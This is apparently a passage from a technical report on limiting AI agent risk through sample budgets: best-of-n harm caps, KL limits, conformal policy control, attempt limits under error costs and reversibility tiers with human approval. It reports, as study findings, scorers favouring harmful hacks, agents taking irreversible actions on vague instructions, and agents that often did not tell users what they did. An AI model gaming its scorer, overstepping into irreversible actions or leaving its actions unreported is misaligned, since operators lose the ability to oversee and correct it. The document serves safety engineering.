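The procedures so far look for the budget with the best average quality. An operator who fears a rare but serious outcome, such as an agent deleting a production database, also needs to know how many candidates the system can draw before that outcome becomes too likely. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times likelier, so an outcome with probability p in an ordinary run has a probability of at most n × p after selection. To keep it within a tolerated rate t, the operator needs

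n ≤ t ÷ p.

If the harm occurs once in 100,000 ordinary runs and the operator can tolerate one in 10,000, n may be at most 10. The rule holds for any scorer, however bad, so the operator doesn't need to know what the scorer overrates.

### When the rule is too strict

Selection nearly reaches the bound when the scorer ranks the harmful outcome highest, as in the example of the deleted test. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, writes the exact factor as a sum of n terms. Each term is a probability that the other candidates don't beat a given output, so the sum approaches n only if almost nothing can beat that output.

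The factor drops quickly for outputs lower in the ranking. Best-of-10 makes an output at the 90th percentile of the scores about 4 times as likely, leaves one at the 77th percentile about as likely as before, and makes one at the median 50 times rarer. Ties also weaken the effect. For example, if half of all outputs pass a pass/fail checker, a harmful output that passes becomes at most twice as likely. An operator who knew where the scorer ranks the harm could often allow a much larger n, but finding out requires examples of the harm, and there may be none.

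The same bound covers harms of different sizes. If each outcome's harm is scored at zero or more, best-of-n multiplies the expected harm by at most n. Jessica Taylor proved a bound of this kind for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its actions. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as picking from the reference distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

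A quantilizer can also achieve higher scores under the same cap. If the system draws 100 candidates and returns one of the 10 best at random, no output becomes more than 10 times as likely as in a single draw, which is also the limit for best-of-10. The returned candidate's average percentile, however, is about 95 instead of 91. This method requires ten times as many candidates, and the higher scores help only if the scorer is reliable near the top.

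The caps multiply when an agent selects at every step, so a cap of 10 for the whole run would allow best-of-2 on only three steps. The operator can allow more selection if the harm is unlikely at every step, whatever happened earlier in the run. For example, if its probability is at most one in 3 million at each of 30 steps, or one in 100,000 per run, best-of-10 at every step raises this to at most one in 10,000 per run. However, it is hard to ensure that the per-step limit holds after any earlier events, because selection can lead the agent into situations that it rarely reaches in ordinary runs.

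### How many clean runs the rule needs

The operator has to estimate p, the probability of harm per run, and a record of runs without harm is weaker evidence than it looks. The chance of seeing no harm in m independent runs is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this when a series of operations has no complications. After 3,000 runs without harm, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That is ten times the tolerance of one in 10,000, so the record would not justify even one draw.

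Combining the two rules, an operator needs 3n/t clean runs to justify best-of-n at a tolerated rate t.

| Tolerated rate | Clean runs for n = 1 | Clean runs for n = 4 | Clean runs for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |

The operator could instead run best-of-10 in a test environment and check only the winners. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, this takes 30,000 clean winners, so the operator must still draw 300,000 candidates but checks only a tenth of them. However, the evidence applies only to the scorer that picked those winners, while a record of ordinary runs remains valid when the scorer changes because the factor of n covers every scorer.

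In either case, the check has to detect the harm, and the test tasks have to resemble the real ones. The rule is practical for tolerances of around 1%, but few operators could collect enough runs to apply it to a disaster that should never happen. Operators would instead have to rely on permissions or sandboxing to make that outcome impossible.

### Why a KL budget cannot replace the cap

Some systems limit KL divergence instead, but this can allow a large increase in a rare harm. Best-of-4 sampling diverges from the reference policy by at most 0.64 nats and can raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 100,000 to at most 4 in 100,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to about 8%.

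To see why, let p be the probability of harm under the reference policy and q its probability under the new one. The cheapest way to get from p to q, in KL terms, is to multiply the probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Any further reshuffling within the two groups adds divergence. The lowest possible KL is therefore

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

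With p = 0.00001 and q = 0.08, the first term is 0.08 × log 8,000, or 0.719, and the second is −0.077. Their sum is 0.642, slightly more than best-of-4's 0.636, so the largest q that fits the budget is just under 8%.

| Candidates (n) | KL at most (nats) | Worst case under best-of-n | Worst case for any policy with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.004% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.010% | 16% |
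| 16 | 1.84 | 0.016% | 20% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.064% | 33% |

Making the reference policy safer does little to improve the KL guarantee. If the harm's ordinary probability were one in a billion instead of one in 100,000, the worst case at 0.64 nats would fall only from 7.9% to 3.9%, while under best-of-4 it would fall to 4 in a billion. To guarantee that a harm with an ordinary probability of 1 in 100,000 stays below 1 in 10,000, a KL budget would have to be about 0.00014 nats, while the divergence of best-of-2 can be over a thousand times that.

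These are worst cases, and a policy trained for some harmless purpose may come nowhere near them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) states what an operator would have to know to rule them out. If the KL divergence from a safe model is at most k bits, the probability of any event is at most

2^((1 + ε)k) × (its probability under the safe model) + δ,

where δ is the chance that the log-ratio of an output differs from its average by more than a fraction ε. The first term works much like a likelihood-ratio cap. In the 8% example, though, the harmful outputs are exactly the ones with an unusual log-ratio, so δ is itself about 8% and the bound permits the harm. A KL budget protects against rare harms only when something else keeps the ratios close to their average.

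The choice of measure depends on the harm. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a language model close to a safer one to reduce copyright risk. It mainly uses KL divergence because courts judge the overall similarity of two works, not a single likely word. It also offers a version with a worst-case guarantee, which limits the probability ratio of every token. If the logarithms of these limits add up to at most K, no complete text becomes more than e^K times as likely as it was under the safer model. A worst-case limit is a better fit for a risk like a deleted database, since a single action can do all the damage.

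A finite KL budget guarantees that an outcome with zero probability under the reference policy stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation distance (the largest change in any event's probability) partly for this reason. But a language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero. According to Kwa and colleagues, raising the proxy score at a fixed KL makes hacks more severe, but also makes them rarer or lowers the quality of other responses. A likelihood-ratio cap bounds the expected harm no matter how severe the hacks are.

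### Letting recorded losses set the cap

The n × p rule assumes the worst about which outputs the optimised system favours. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses data instead. It starts from a safe policy, an optimised policy whose risk is unknown and a risk level that the user states, and it calculates how far to move from the first policy towards the second. Conformal methods are statistical procedures that use labelled records to give a guarantee about the next case, without assuming a particular model of the data. This one has six steps:

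1. Run the safe policy and record a loss for every action, for example 1 if it did harm and 0 if it didn't. Set some of the records aside for calibration.
2. State α, the highest acceptable average loss.
3. For a trial value of β, clip the optimised policy. Each action gets either its probability under the optimised policy or β times its probability under the safe one, whichever is smaller. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
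4. Weight each calibration record by how much likelier the clipped policy makes its action, and take the weighted average of the losses. To be cautious, include one imaginary record with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight.
5. Begin with a β so small that the clipped policy equals the safe one, and increase it until the estimated risk first exceeds α. Keep the last β before that.
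6. In deployment, draw from the clipped policy by rejection sampling, which proposes actions and discards some of them at random.

Suppose an agent can take three kinds of action. The safe policy takes a routine action 90% of the time, a better one 9% and a harmful one 1%. Training changes these shares to 20%, 50% and 30%.

| β | Routine | Better | Harmful | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
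| 0.22 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | 29% | 64% | 7.1% | 7.1 |
| 30 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30 |

At β = 2, the agent takes the better action five times as often as the safe policy does, and harm stays at 5%. The true likelihood-ratio cap is 5, not 2, because the clipped probabilities add up to only 0.4, and rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by 2.5. An operator who also needs a cap on rare disasters should therefore calculate it after rescaling.

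With enough data and α = 5%, the search would stop at β = 2. With 1,000 calibration records, 10 of them harmful, the imaginary harmful record makes it stop just below β = 1.7, where the true harm rate is 4.6%. With 100 records, one of them harmful, it stops at about β = 0.7. The true harm rate is then only 2.6%, but the agent takes the better action 23% of the time instead of 41%. With more records, the operator can use more of the stated tolerance.

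The search goes upwards from the safe end because risk does not always rise with β. If training had left the harmful action at 1% and raised the better one to 79%, the optimised policy would be as safe as the original, but the harm rate at β = 1 would be 3.3%. Clipping removes most of the routine actions while the better ones are still scarce, so harmful actions make up a larger share of what remains. With α = 3%, the search would stop at a β of about 0.9 and never reach the fully optimised policy. It can miss a good setting like this because it does not skip over bad ones to reach it.

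Rejection sampling can propose actions from either policy. If they come from the optimised policy, the system accepts each with probability β × (safe probability ÷ optimised probability), capped at 1. At β = 2 in the table, this takes 2.5 proposals per action on average, compared with 5 when proposing from the safe policy. Drawing extra candidates from the optimised policy this way brings the behaviour closer to the safe policy, which is the opposite of their effect in best-of-n.

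### What the guarantee promises

In symbols, the theorem is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record takes another's place. In words, the average loss stays within the stated risk, plus an allowance for how much the choice of β depends on single records. In the example with 1,000 records, one additional harmful record would lower β by about 14%.

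With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the method guarantees a risk of at most 5.95%, which most operators would accept. With α at one in 10,000 and the same ε, the limit is about 1%, a hundred times the stated risk. For very rare harms, the method therefore needs an extremely stable β as well as many records. Even with a negligible ε and no harm in the record, allowing a tenfold ratio at a tolerance of one in 10,000 takes about 100,000 runs, because the method adds an imaginary harmful record. This is a third of what the n × p rule needs, because the conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and not with 95% confidence.

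The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the records come from several rounds of earlier policies, computing those weights takes too long, so Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposed actions, and that sample may miss the true maximum.

The safe policy must meet the stated risk. Prinster and colleagues call this a mild requirement, since any existing system will do if its risk is at most α. That is true when α is 20%, but when α is one in 10,000, a clean record may be too short to show that the policy qualifies. The search will at least stay with the safe policy if that policy's estimated risk already exceeds α.

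### How far the experiments go

The experiment closest to ordinary chatbot use tested a related method from the same paper, which sets a threshold on a filter, rather than policy control. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. With targets from 0.5% to 10% and 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below the target. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims true or false by comparing each one with a reference answer.

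Policy control first appeared in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data points to have labelled next. Prinster and colleagues tested it on three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, and used an artificial rule to mark some points as infeasible. Each run began with 48 points, about 10 of them for calibration, and the algorithm then made 10 further choices. The method kept violations at the stated level of α = 0.2, and the prediction error still fell, in some cases further than without control.

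Only the third experiment applied policy control to a language model, a small one with 14 million parameters. The model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design, where certain neighbouring symbols make a sequence infeasible. The researchers retrained it over 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences. Without control, the share of infeasible samples soon rose above 80%. Policy control held that share near the chosen level, and with α above 0.6 the search did slightly better than without control, probably because it wasted fewer samples.

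These results support the claim that the method turns a stated risk into a working limit. But an α of 0.2 or 0.6 suits an experiment in which a failure only wastes a sample, and it is thousands of times higher than the risk of deleting a database that an operator would accept. None of the experiments used an agent that calls tools.

Rejection sampling can't undo an action that the agent has already carried out, so the system would have to apply the method to each proposed action before the agent takes it, or to complete runs inside a sandbox. Rejection sampling also needs the probability of each action under both policies, which an operator who uses a model through a commercial interface often can't obtain.

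Best-of-n partly avoids this problem, because the likelihood ratio of an output at percentile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which depends only on the ranking. An operator can score a pool of recorded runs and weight their losses by this factor to estimate how harm changes with n, just as a sweep does for quality. However, the theorem does not cover this use, because it requires every output's probability to change gradually with the setting, and best-of-n suppresses the lowest-ranked outputs too abruptly.

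Even where the probabilities are available, the guarantee covers only the average over all contexts, so a 5% risk could mean almost no harm on 95% of tasks and near-certain harm on the rest. An operator with a known high-risk group of tasks should calibrate separately for that group. The guarantee also depends on the mix of contexts staying the same, which only monitoring after deployment can confirm.

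### Stating the risk instead of the setting

Despite its limits, the method lets the operator set the risk they want directly, without finding the right setting by trial and error. An α of 5% means the same thing on every workload, unlike a λ of 5 or a KL budget of 2 nats. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a search over a two-dimensional function that had infeasible regions. The standard method violated the constraint more than 40% of the time at three sampling temperatures, and the user could not have predicted the rate from the temperature. With policy control and α = 0.4, the rate was well below 40% at all three.

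Someone still has to choose the value of α. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on unsolved problems in the theory of agents, asks how anyone would select the acceptable risk for a quantilizer, or find a distribution to trust. It warns that loosening the setting will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. This is a reason to fix the tolerance before looking at the performance curve.

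Certification schemes turn a tolerated risk into a formal limit and specify what happens when the evidence falls short. In Seldonian algorithms, a framework from 2019, the user might require that the probability of harm be at most 5%, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data show with high confidence that it complies. Prinster and colleagues point out that such an algorithm certifies its own solutions but, unlike clipping, cannot make someone else's unsafe model safe to use. However, the Seldonian guarantee holds with high probability, whereas theirs permits occasional violations as long as the average risk stays within the limit.

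*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a certifier for industrial plant controllers trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. Before any test, the operator writes a contract with four parts: the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default), the certifier's error level (10%) and a conventional controller as the fallback. The certifier estimates a new controller's risk and adds a safety margin learned from other controllers. If the total is at most 5%, the plant uses the new controller. If the estimate alone exceeds 5%, the certifier rejects the controller. Otherwise, the certifier abstains and the plant uses the fallback.

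In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and the certifier reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. When real conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%. The margin came from about 500 other controllers, trained with 18 combinations of settings and many random seeds. An operator with one language-model agent has no such population, so they could adopt the contract more easily than the statistical method.

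*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) builds the fallback into the sampling. The operator has k models and assumes at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the system draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average of all k. After R rounds without an acceptance, it returns nothing.

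The chance of returning a given output in any one round is at most the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. Over R rounds, the probability of harm is therefore at most R times the average rate among the safe models. This is the n × p rule again, with R in place of n. If the safe models cause harm once in 100,000 runs and the operator tolerates one in 10,000, R can be at most 10. A smaller R is safer but leaves more requests unanswered. If the models agree enough to accept 30% of candidates, the system returns nothing 3% of the time with 10 rounds and 24% with 4.

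## How should the cost of errors and irreversible actions change the budget?

A risk cap suits a harm that the operator wants almost never to happen. Most errors are more ordinary, such as a patch with a subtle bug or a refund to the wrong customer, and an operator will accept some of them in return for the agent's correct work. For these errors, the number of attempts to allow depends on how much harm a wrong result does compared with the benefit of a correct one.

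High stakes can justify either a larger or a smaller budget. When a correct answer is worth more, it makes sense to use more compute looking for one. But a bad answer that the scorer wrongly accepts also does more damage, and more attempts produce more of these answers. If the benefit and the damage both grow tenfold, their ratio stays the same while the compute matters less relative to both, which favours a larger budget. If the damage grows faster than the benefit, the budget should shrink.

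### Charging for wrong answers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The researchers generated 200 solutions to each problem with each model and submitted the first one that passed the benchmark's own unit tests. They then checked whether the submission was correct using HumanEval+, a much fuller set of hidden tests. A correct submission earned 1 point and no submission scored 0. For wrong submissions, they tested penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. They shuffled the solutions 1,000 times and averaged the score for every limit up to 200 attempts.

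When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four models, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The calculation ignored the cost of compute, so the limit came entirely from the penalty for wrong answers. When that penalty was high enough relative to the reward, the best limit was zero, and the operator would do better not to use the model. Wrong solutions that passed the tests also broke requested naming and formatting conventions more often than correct ones did, so counting only bugs probably understates the harm they do.

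The figure of 5 is specific to these models and this benchmark. The share of wrong submissions rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama. The slower rise allowed much higher limits at low ratios, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference between the models. GPT-4o gained so little from extra attempts that its curves were nearly flat. Current models solve almost all of HumanEval, so an operator would have to repeat the measurement on tasks the model still sometimes fails.

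### Why a few attempts can be best

Suppose first that all tasks are equally hard. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, b the chance that it is wrong and passes, and R the cost of a wrong submission divided by the benefit of a correct one. Each attempt is worth a − R × b on average. Earlier failures don't change this value, so if the first attempt is worth making, so is every later one. If compute is free, the best limit on attempts is infinite when R is below a/b and zero when R is above it.

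Mixing easy and hard tasks creates a finite limit. In an example workload, 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard. An attempt is correct 80% of the time on an easy task and 5% of the time on a hard one. The checker accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first attempt that passes. The table shows the results per 100 tasks, with each correct submission worth 1 point.

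| Limit on attempts | Correct | Wrong | Score at ratio 1 | Score at ratio 4 | Score at ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 51.0 | **37.0** |
| 2 | 77.4 | 5.4 | 72.0 | **55.7** | 34.1 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 6.9 | **73.3** | 52.8 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 8.1 | 73.1 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| 16 | 84.4 | 14.0 | 70.4 | 28.4 | −27.5 |

The best limit is 3 attempts at a ratio of 1, 2 at a ratio of 4, and 1 at a ratio of 8. Above a ratio of about 19, even the first attempt loses points on average.

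As with late acceptances under early stopping, this happens because the remaining tasks are increasingly the hard ones. Hard tasks make up 54% of those remaining after one rejection, 85% after two, and 96% after three. An attempt at a hard task produces an accepted wrong answer 9.5% of the time and a correct one only 5% of the time, so continuing loses points at any ratio above about 0.5.

In the same example, higher stakes can raise the limit to 3 attempts, but no further while the ratio stays at 1. When the system makes a third attempt, it gains about 8% of the value of a correct answer. If an attempt costs 10 cents and a correct answer is worth $1, that gain is about 8 cents, so the limit should be 2. If a correct answer is worth $10, the gain is about 80 cents and the third attempt is worth making. A fourth attempt loses points even before the cost of compute, however high the stakes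 are.

Stroebl and colleagues use the same two-group model, with values estimated from Llama 3.1 8B. In their estimates, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong answers. The best limit is 3 attempts at a ratio of 0.7, 2 at a ratio of 1 and 1 at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 10 it is zero, as it was for almost every model they analysed. Their printed formula for the chance of reaching a given attempt is slightly wrong, because it uses the updated shares of easy and hard tasks instead of the original ones. This error changes the height of the curves but not the best limit, since it can't turn a gain from one more attempt into a loss.

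### Reading the limit from a pilot

An operator can set the attempt limit without knowing which tasks are easy. A submission that is correct with probability c is worth c − R × (1 − c), which is positive only if c exceeds R/(1 + R). That threshold is 50% when R is 1, 80% when R is 4 and 89% when R is 8. The operator can group the accepted candidates in a labelled pilot by the attempt on which they passed, and stop before the first group whose accuracy is below the threshold. In the example, acceptances are correct 95% of the time on the first attempt, 87% on the second, 66% on the third and 45% on the fourth, which gives the same limits as the table.

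The budget depends heavily on the quality of the labels. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to re-check mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of them on problems that needed 2 attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% on problems that needed 3 or 4, and 49% on problems that needed 5 to 8. These rates leave out problems on which every attempt passed, so an operator's overall rates would probably be lower. A language model with 72 billion parameters, doing the same check, rejected only 7%, 10% and 13%. At a ratio of 4, an operator using the model's labels could allow up to 8 attempts, because every group meets the 80% threshold, but no group meets it by the experts' labels.

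If a system submits the top-rated candidate instead of the first one that passes, the operator can run an ordinary sweep with wrong candidates labelled −R instead of 0, and pick the n with the highest average. The labels can also reflect the harm of submitting nothing. If declining does d times as much harm as a correct answer does good, for example because a customer has to wait another day, R becomes (R − d)/(1 + d). With R = 4 and d = 0.5, the ratio drops from 4 to about 2.3.

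Better checking usually helps more than a better choice of limit. At a ratio of 8, the best limit in the example is one attempt, which scores 37 points. Adding a second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, raises the best limit to 4 attempts and the score to 76. A human reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong patches and approves all the correct ones can have a similar effect, reducing the ratio from 8 to 1.6 and raising the best limit to 3 attempts, if we ignore the reviewer's time. When errors do a lot of harm, an operator should therefore add checks that make different mistakes before allowing more attempts.

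### When every attempt changes the world

All these calculations assume that only the submitted candidate has consequences, as when an agent writes 16 patches in 16 copies of a repository. The assumption fails when the agent makes 16 attempts to book a flight, because each attempt may leave a booking behind.

When an agent compares n candidates before acting, n × p is only an upper bound on the probability of a rare harm, and a good scorer can make that probability much lower. When the agent carries out all n attempts, the probability is about n × p, and no scorer can reduce it because the harm happens before the scorer can evaluate the result. Such an agent should compare its options in advance and act once, or practise in an environment where its actions have no real consequences.

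Where the agent can return to a saved state, the remaining question is how often to check its work. Zhao and colleagues derive the cheapest interval between checks when a failed check sends the agent back to the last good state:

k = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), with β = −log(1 − ε),

where ε is the error rate per step and c is the cost of a check, measured in model calls. With their measured values of 4.9% and 0.87, k is 3.8, in line with the four-step interval that won their test. The formula assumes that every step can be undone. Rolling back can't cross an irreversible action, so the agent needs a check immediately before each one, whatever the interval says.

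An agent can test actions most faithfully in a resettable copy of its environment. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, saved the state of a virtual machine and tried three candidate actions in it, resetting it after each one. A language model judge then chose an action after seeing real screenshots of each result. The copies differed from the live machine in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly in details such as advertisements on web pages.

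These perfect previews hardly helped when the agent also had a tutorial for its task. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B completed 57.4% of desktop tasks without previews and between 57.5% and 58.0% with them, depending on how many steps ahead it looked. The judge often failed to recognise progress or success even when it was shown the outcome. A faithful copy therefore removes prediction errors but not judgement errors. The copy also protects the outside world only if the two aren't connected, since resetting a virtual machine doesn't recall an email it has sent.

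Agents that use live websites often have no copy of the site to test actions on. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that explores a site by trying actions and going back. It treats scrolling, searching and similar actions as harmless, and requests that modify server data as a sign of a permanent change. After a permanent change, it discards everything it had explored and starts a new search from the current page. This keeps the search consistent but doesn't undo the action.

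The last option is a simulator, but any errors it makes will carry over into the scores. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 when it looked ahead with a program that reproduced its environment exactly, and 0.0 when a language model predicted the outcomes instead. A simple rule that used no simulator scored 5.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, because the planner looked only two steps ahead with it instead of three, and unreadable predictions counted as "nothing changes".

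*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) shows how such errors grow with the number of candidates. An agent played Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at the same time, and a language model predicted the board after each of up to 10 candidate moves. Choosing among more candidates won more territory when the model had the other players' orders. Without those orders, the predicted gain kept growing with the number of candidates but the real gain did not.

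### Robots that rehearse their movements

Khattar and colleagues tested this directly in a robot-arm experiment by adding errors to the scoring simulator but not to the world in which the arm acted. The errors were noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, and a simulated arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. They ran each of the 60 task variants for ten episodes with each combination of error and number of candidates.

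| | One movement, no selection | Best of 75, accurate simulator | Best of 75, faulty simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Selection still helped on average, but the faults removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations. Under position noise, the most damaging fault, selecting among 75 candidates raised safe completion by less than one point.

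Some of the unsafe movements were correctly predicted to be unsafe but chosen anyway because they made more progress, while others were wrongly predicted to be safe. To isolate the second kind, a strict rule was applied to decisions saved from the runs with position noise. The rule discarded every movement with a predicted violation and took the one with the most progress from the rest. It chose an unsafe movement at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75 candidates. In separate runs under the original scoring rule, the number of missed unsafe movements rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Filtering on the scorer's predictions can't catch these movements, because the scorer predicts that they are safe.

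Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may come from a difference in which decisions were counted. With 5 candidates, the strict rule found no movement that looked safe at 268 decisions, and the count of 95 leaves these out. With 75 candidates, it always found one, so the count of 161 includes those decisions, which were presumably the more dangerous ones. An agent that is relied on to decline when nothing looks safe will therefore rarely decline if its budget is large enough, because at least one candidate will nearly always look safe.

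The steepest reversals come from small groups that the researchers selected after seeing the results. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, but each figure is based on ten episodes. In obstacle-avoidance tasks, with 50 episodes per figure, safe completion fell from 34% with 30 candidates to 14% with 50, then partly recovered at 75. On the hardest human-safety tasks, the drop from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75 is only about 1.4 standard errors. With 18 episodes per task instead of ten, that drop was from 77% to 64%, so it is probably real, but the obstacle-avoidance pattern weakened.

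Neither remedy worked everywhere. Soft selection raised safe completion by 1 to 4 points at its best settings. It also reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for the weak arm, from 9.5% to 7.2% for the strong arm, and from 9.8% to 8.2% under position noise. Very soft selection removed most of the benefit of having 75 candidates.

The other remedy changed how much the scorer weighed safety against progress. For each kind of error, the researchers fitted one pair of weights to make the chosen movements score well in the accurate simulator. They then compared soft selection under the fitted weights with soft selection under the original weights.

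| Simulator error | Safe completion, original → fitted weights | Violations, original → fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Noise in object positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

On the hardest human-safety tasks, the fitted weights did much better than this, with 43 safe completions in 50 episodes compared with 34. They made both measures worse for the weak arm. Under position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, so the system ignored predicted violations. The fit also needed accurate scores for every candidate at hundreds of decisions, so an operator could use it only with an accurate simulator for calibration that is too slow or expensive for live use.

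### What can an operator really undo?

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, each with a default policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
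| R2 | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure or permanent deletion | Never act autonomously |

An action's reversibility class doesn't measure how much harm the action does. Sending an unwanted meeting reminder is irreversible but trivial, while a website outage can be easy to reverse and still be very expensive.

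Their experiments show that an undo command is not enough to make an action reversible. In one test, a second person changed a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the agent's backup erased that person's work in all eight cases. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person when both edits touched the same line. In Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the documented way to undo a commit lost the record of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and recovered a formatted draft in none of them. Before treating an action as reversible, an operator should therefore test the recovery in the real environment, including the case where someone else has since made changes.

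The class labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. When one of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI suggestions, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools and were stricter for 67. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a kind of irreversibility that tool labels miss. If an agent makes a change without the committee approval it needed, resetting the database field afterwards doesn't supply that approval.

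Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified almost a million tool calls made through the company's public interface. It found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications from limited context and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where most work is easy to undo. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a run of 100 calls would include an irreversible one more than half the time if such calls were spread evenly.

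Other counts give much higher figures because they measure different things. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) finds that 22% of tool calls in two agent benchmarks had external effects, but it counts every call that pays, refunds, deletes, updates, sends or creates something, and many of those can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels place 21.5% of tools in class R4, but that is a share of available tools, not of the calls agents make.

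Operators can't rely on agents to become more careful by themselves when an action is dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for managing computer systems. The agents went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was limited, and in 64.0% when it was broad or irreversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that, in one condition, four of 13 agents did act more often when the action could be undone, by 21 to 44 percentage points. That would be sensible if they told the user, who can't undo an action without knowing about it. But in another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

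### Budgets by tier

Published schemes use reversibility mainly to decide whether an agent may act, not how many candidates it should compare first. *POLAR* (2026), for example, scores each tool call by how well another call could reverse it. A call with an exact inverse gets full weight, one that can only be compensated for gets less, depending on what the compensation fails to restore, and one with an external side effect gets zero. The table below extends this idea to sample budgets by combining how serious an error would be with how easily it could be undone. The table is inferred from the evidence in this section and earlier ones, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

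| Kind of action | Samples | Scorer | Human approval | If no candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap error, tested undo (editing code on a separate branch) | The best n from a sweep | The usual one | None, but the agent reports what it did | Return the best attempt, marked as unverified |
| Cheap error, no undo (a routine internal reminder) | A few drafts, then one action with no retries | The usual one, with a minimum score | A daily allowance, approved in advance | Skip the action |
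| Costly error, tested undo (changing a database that has a backup) | The best limit at the real cost ratio, with every attempt in a copy | A second check that makes different mistakes | Before the change goes live | Hand the task to a person |
| Costly error, no undo (paying a supplier, deleting records) | One, or a few if both the cost ratio and the risk cap allow it | Several independent checks, each able to reject | Every action | Decline |

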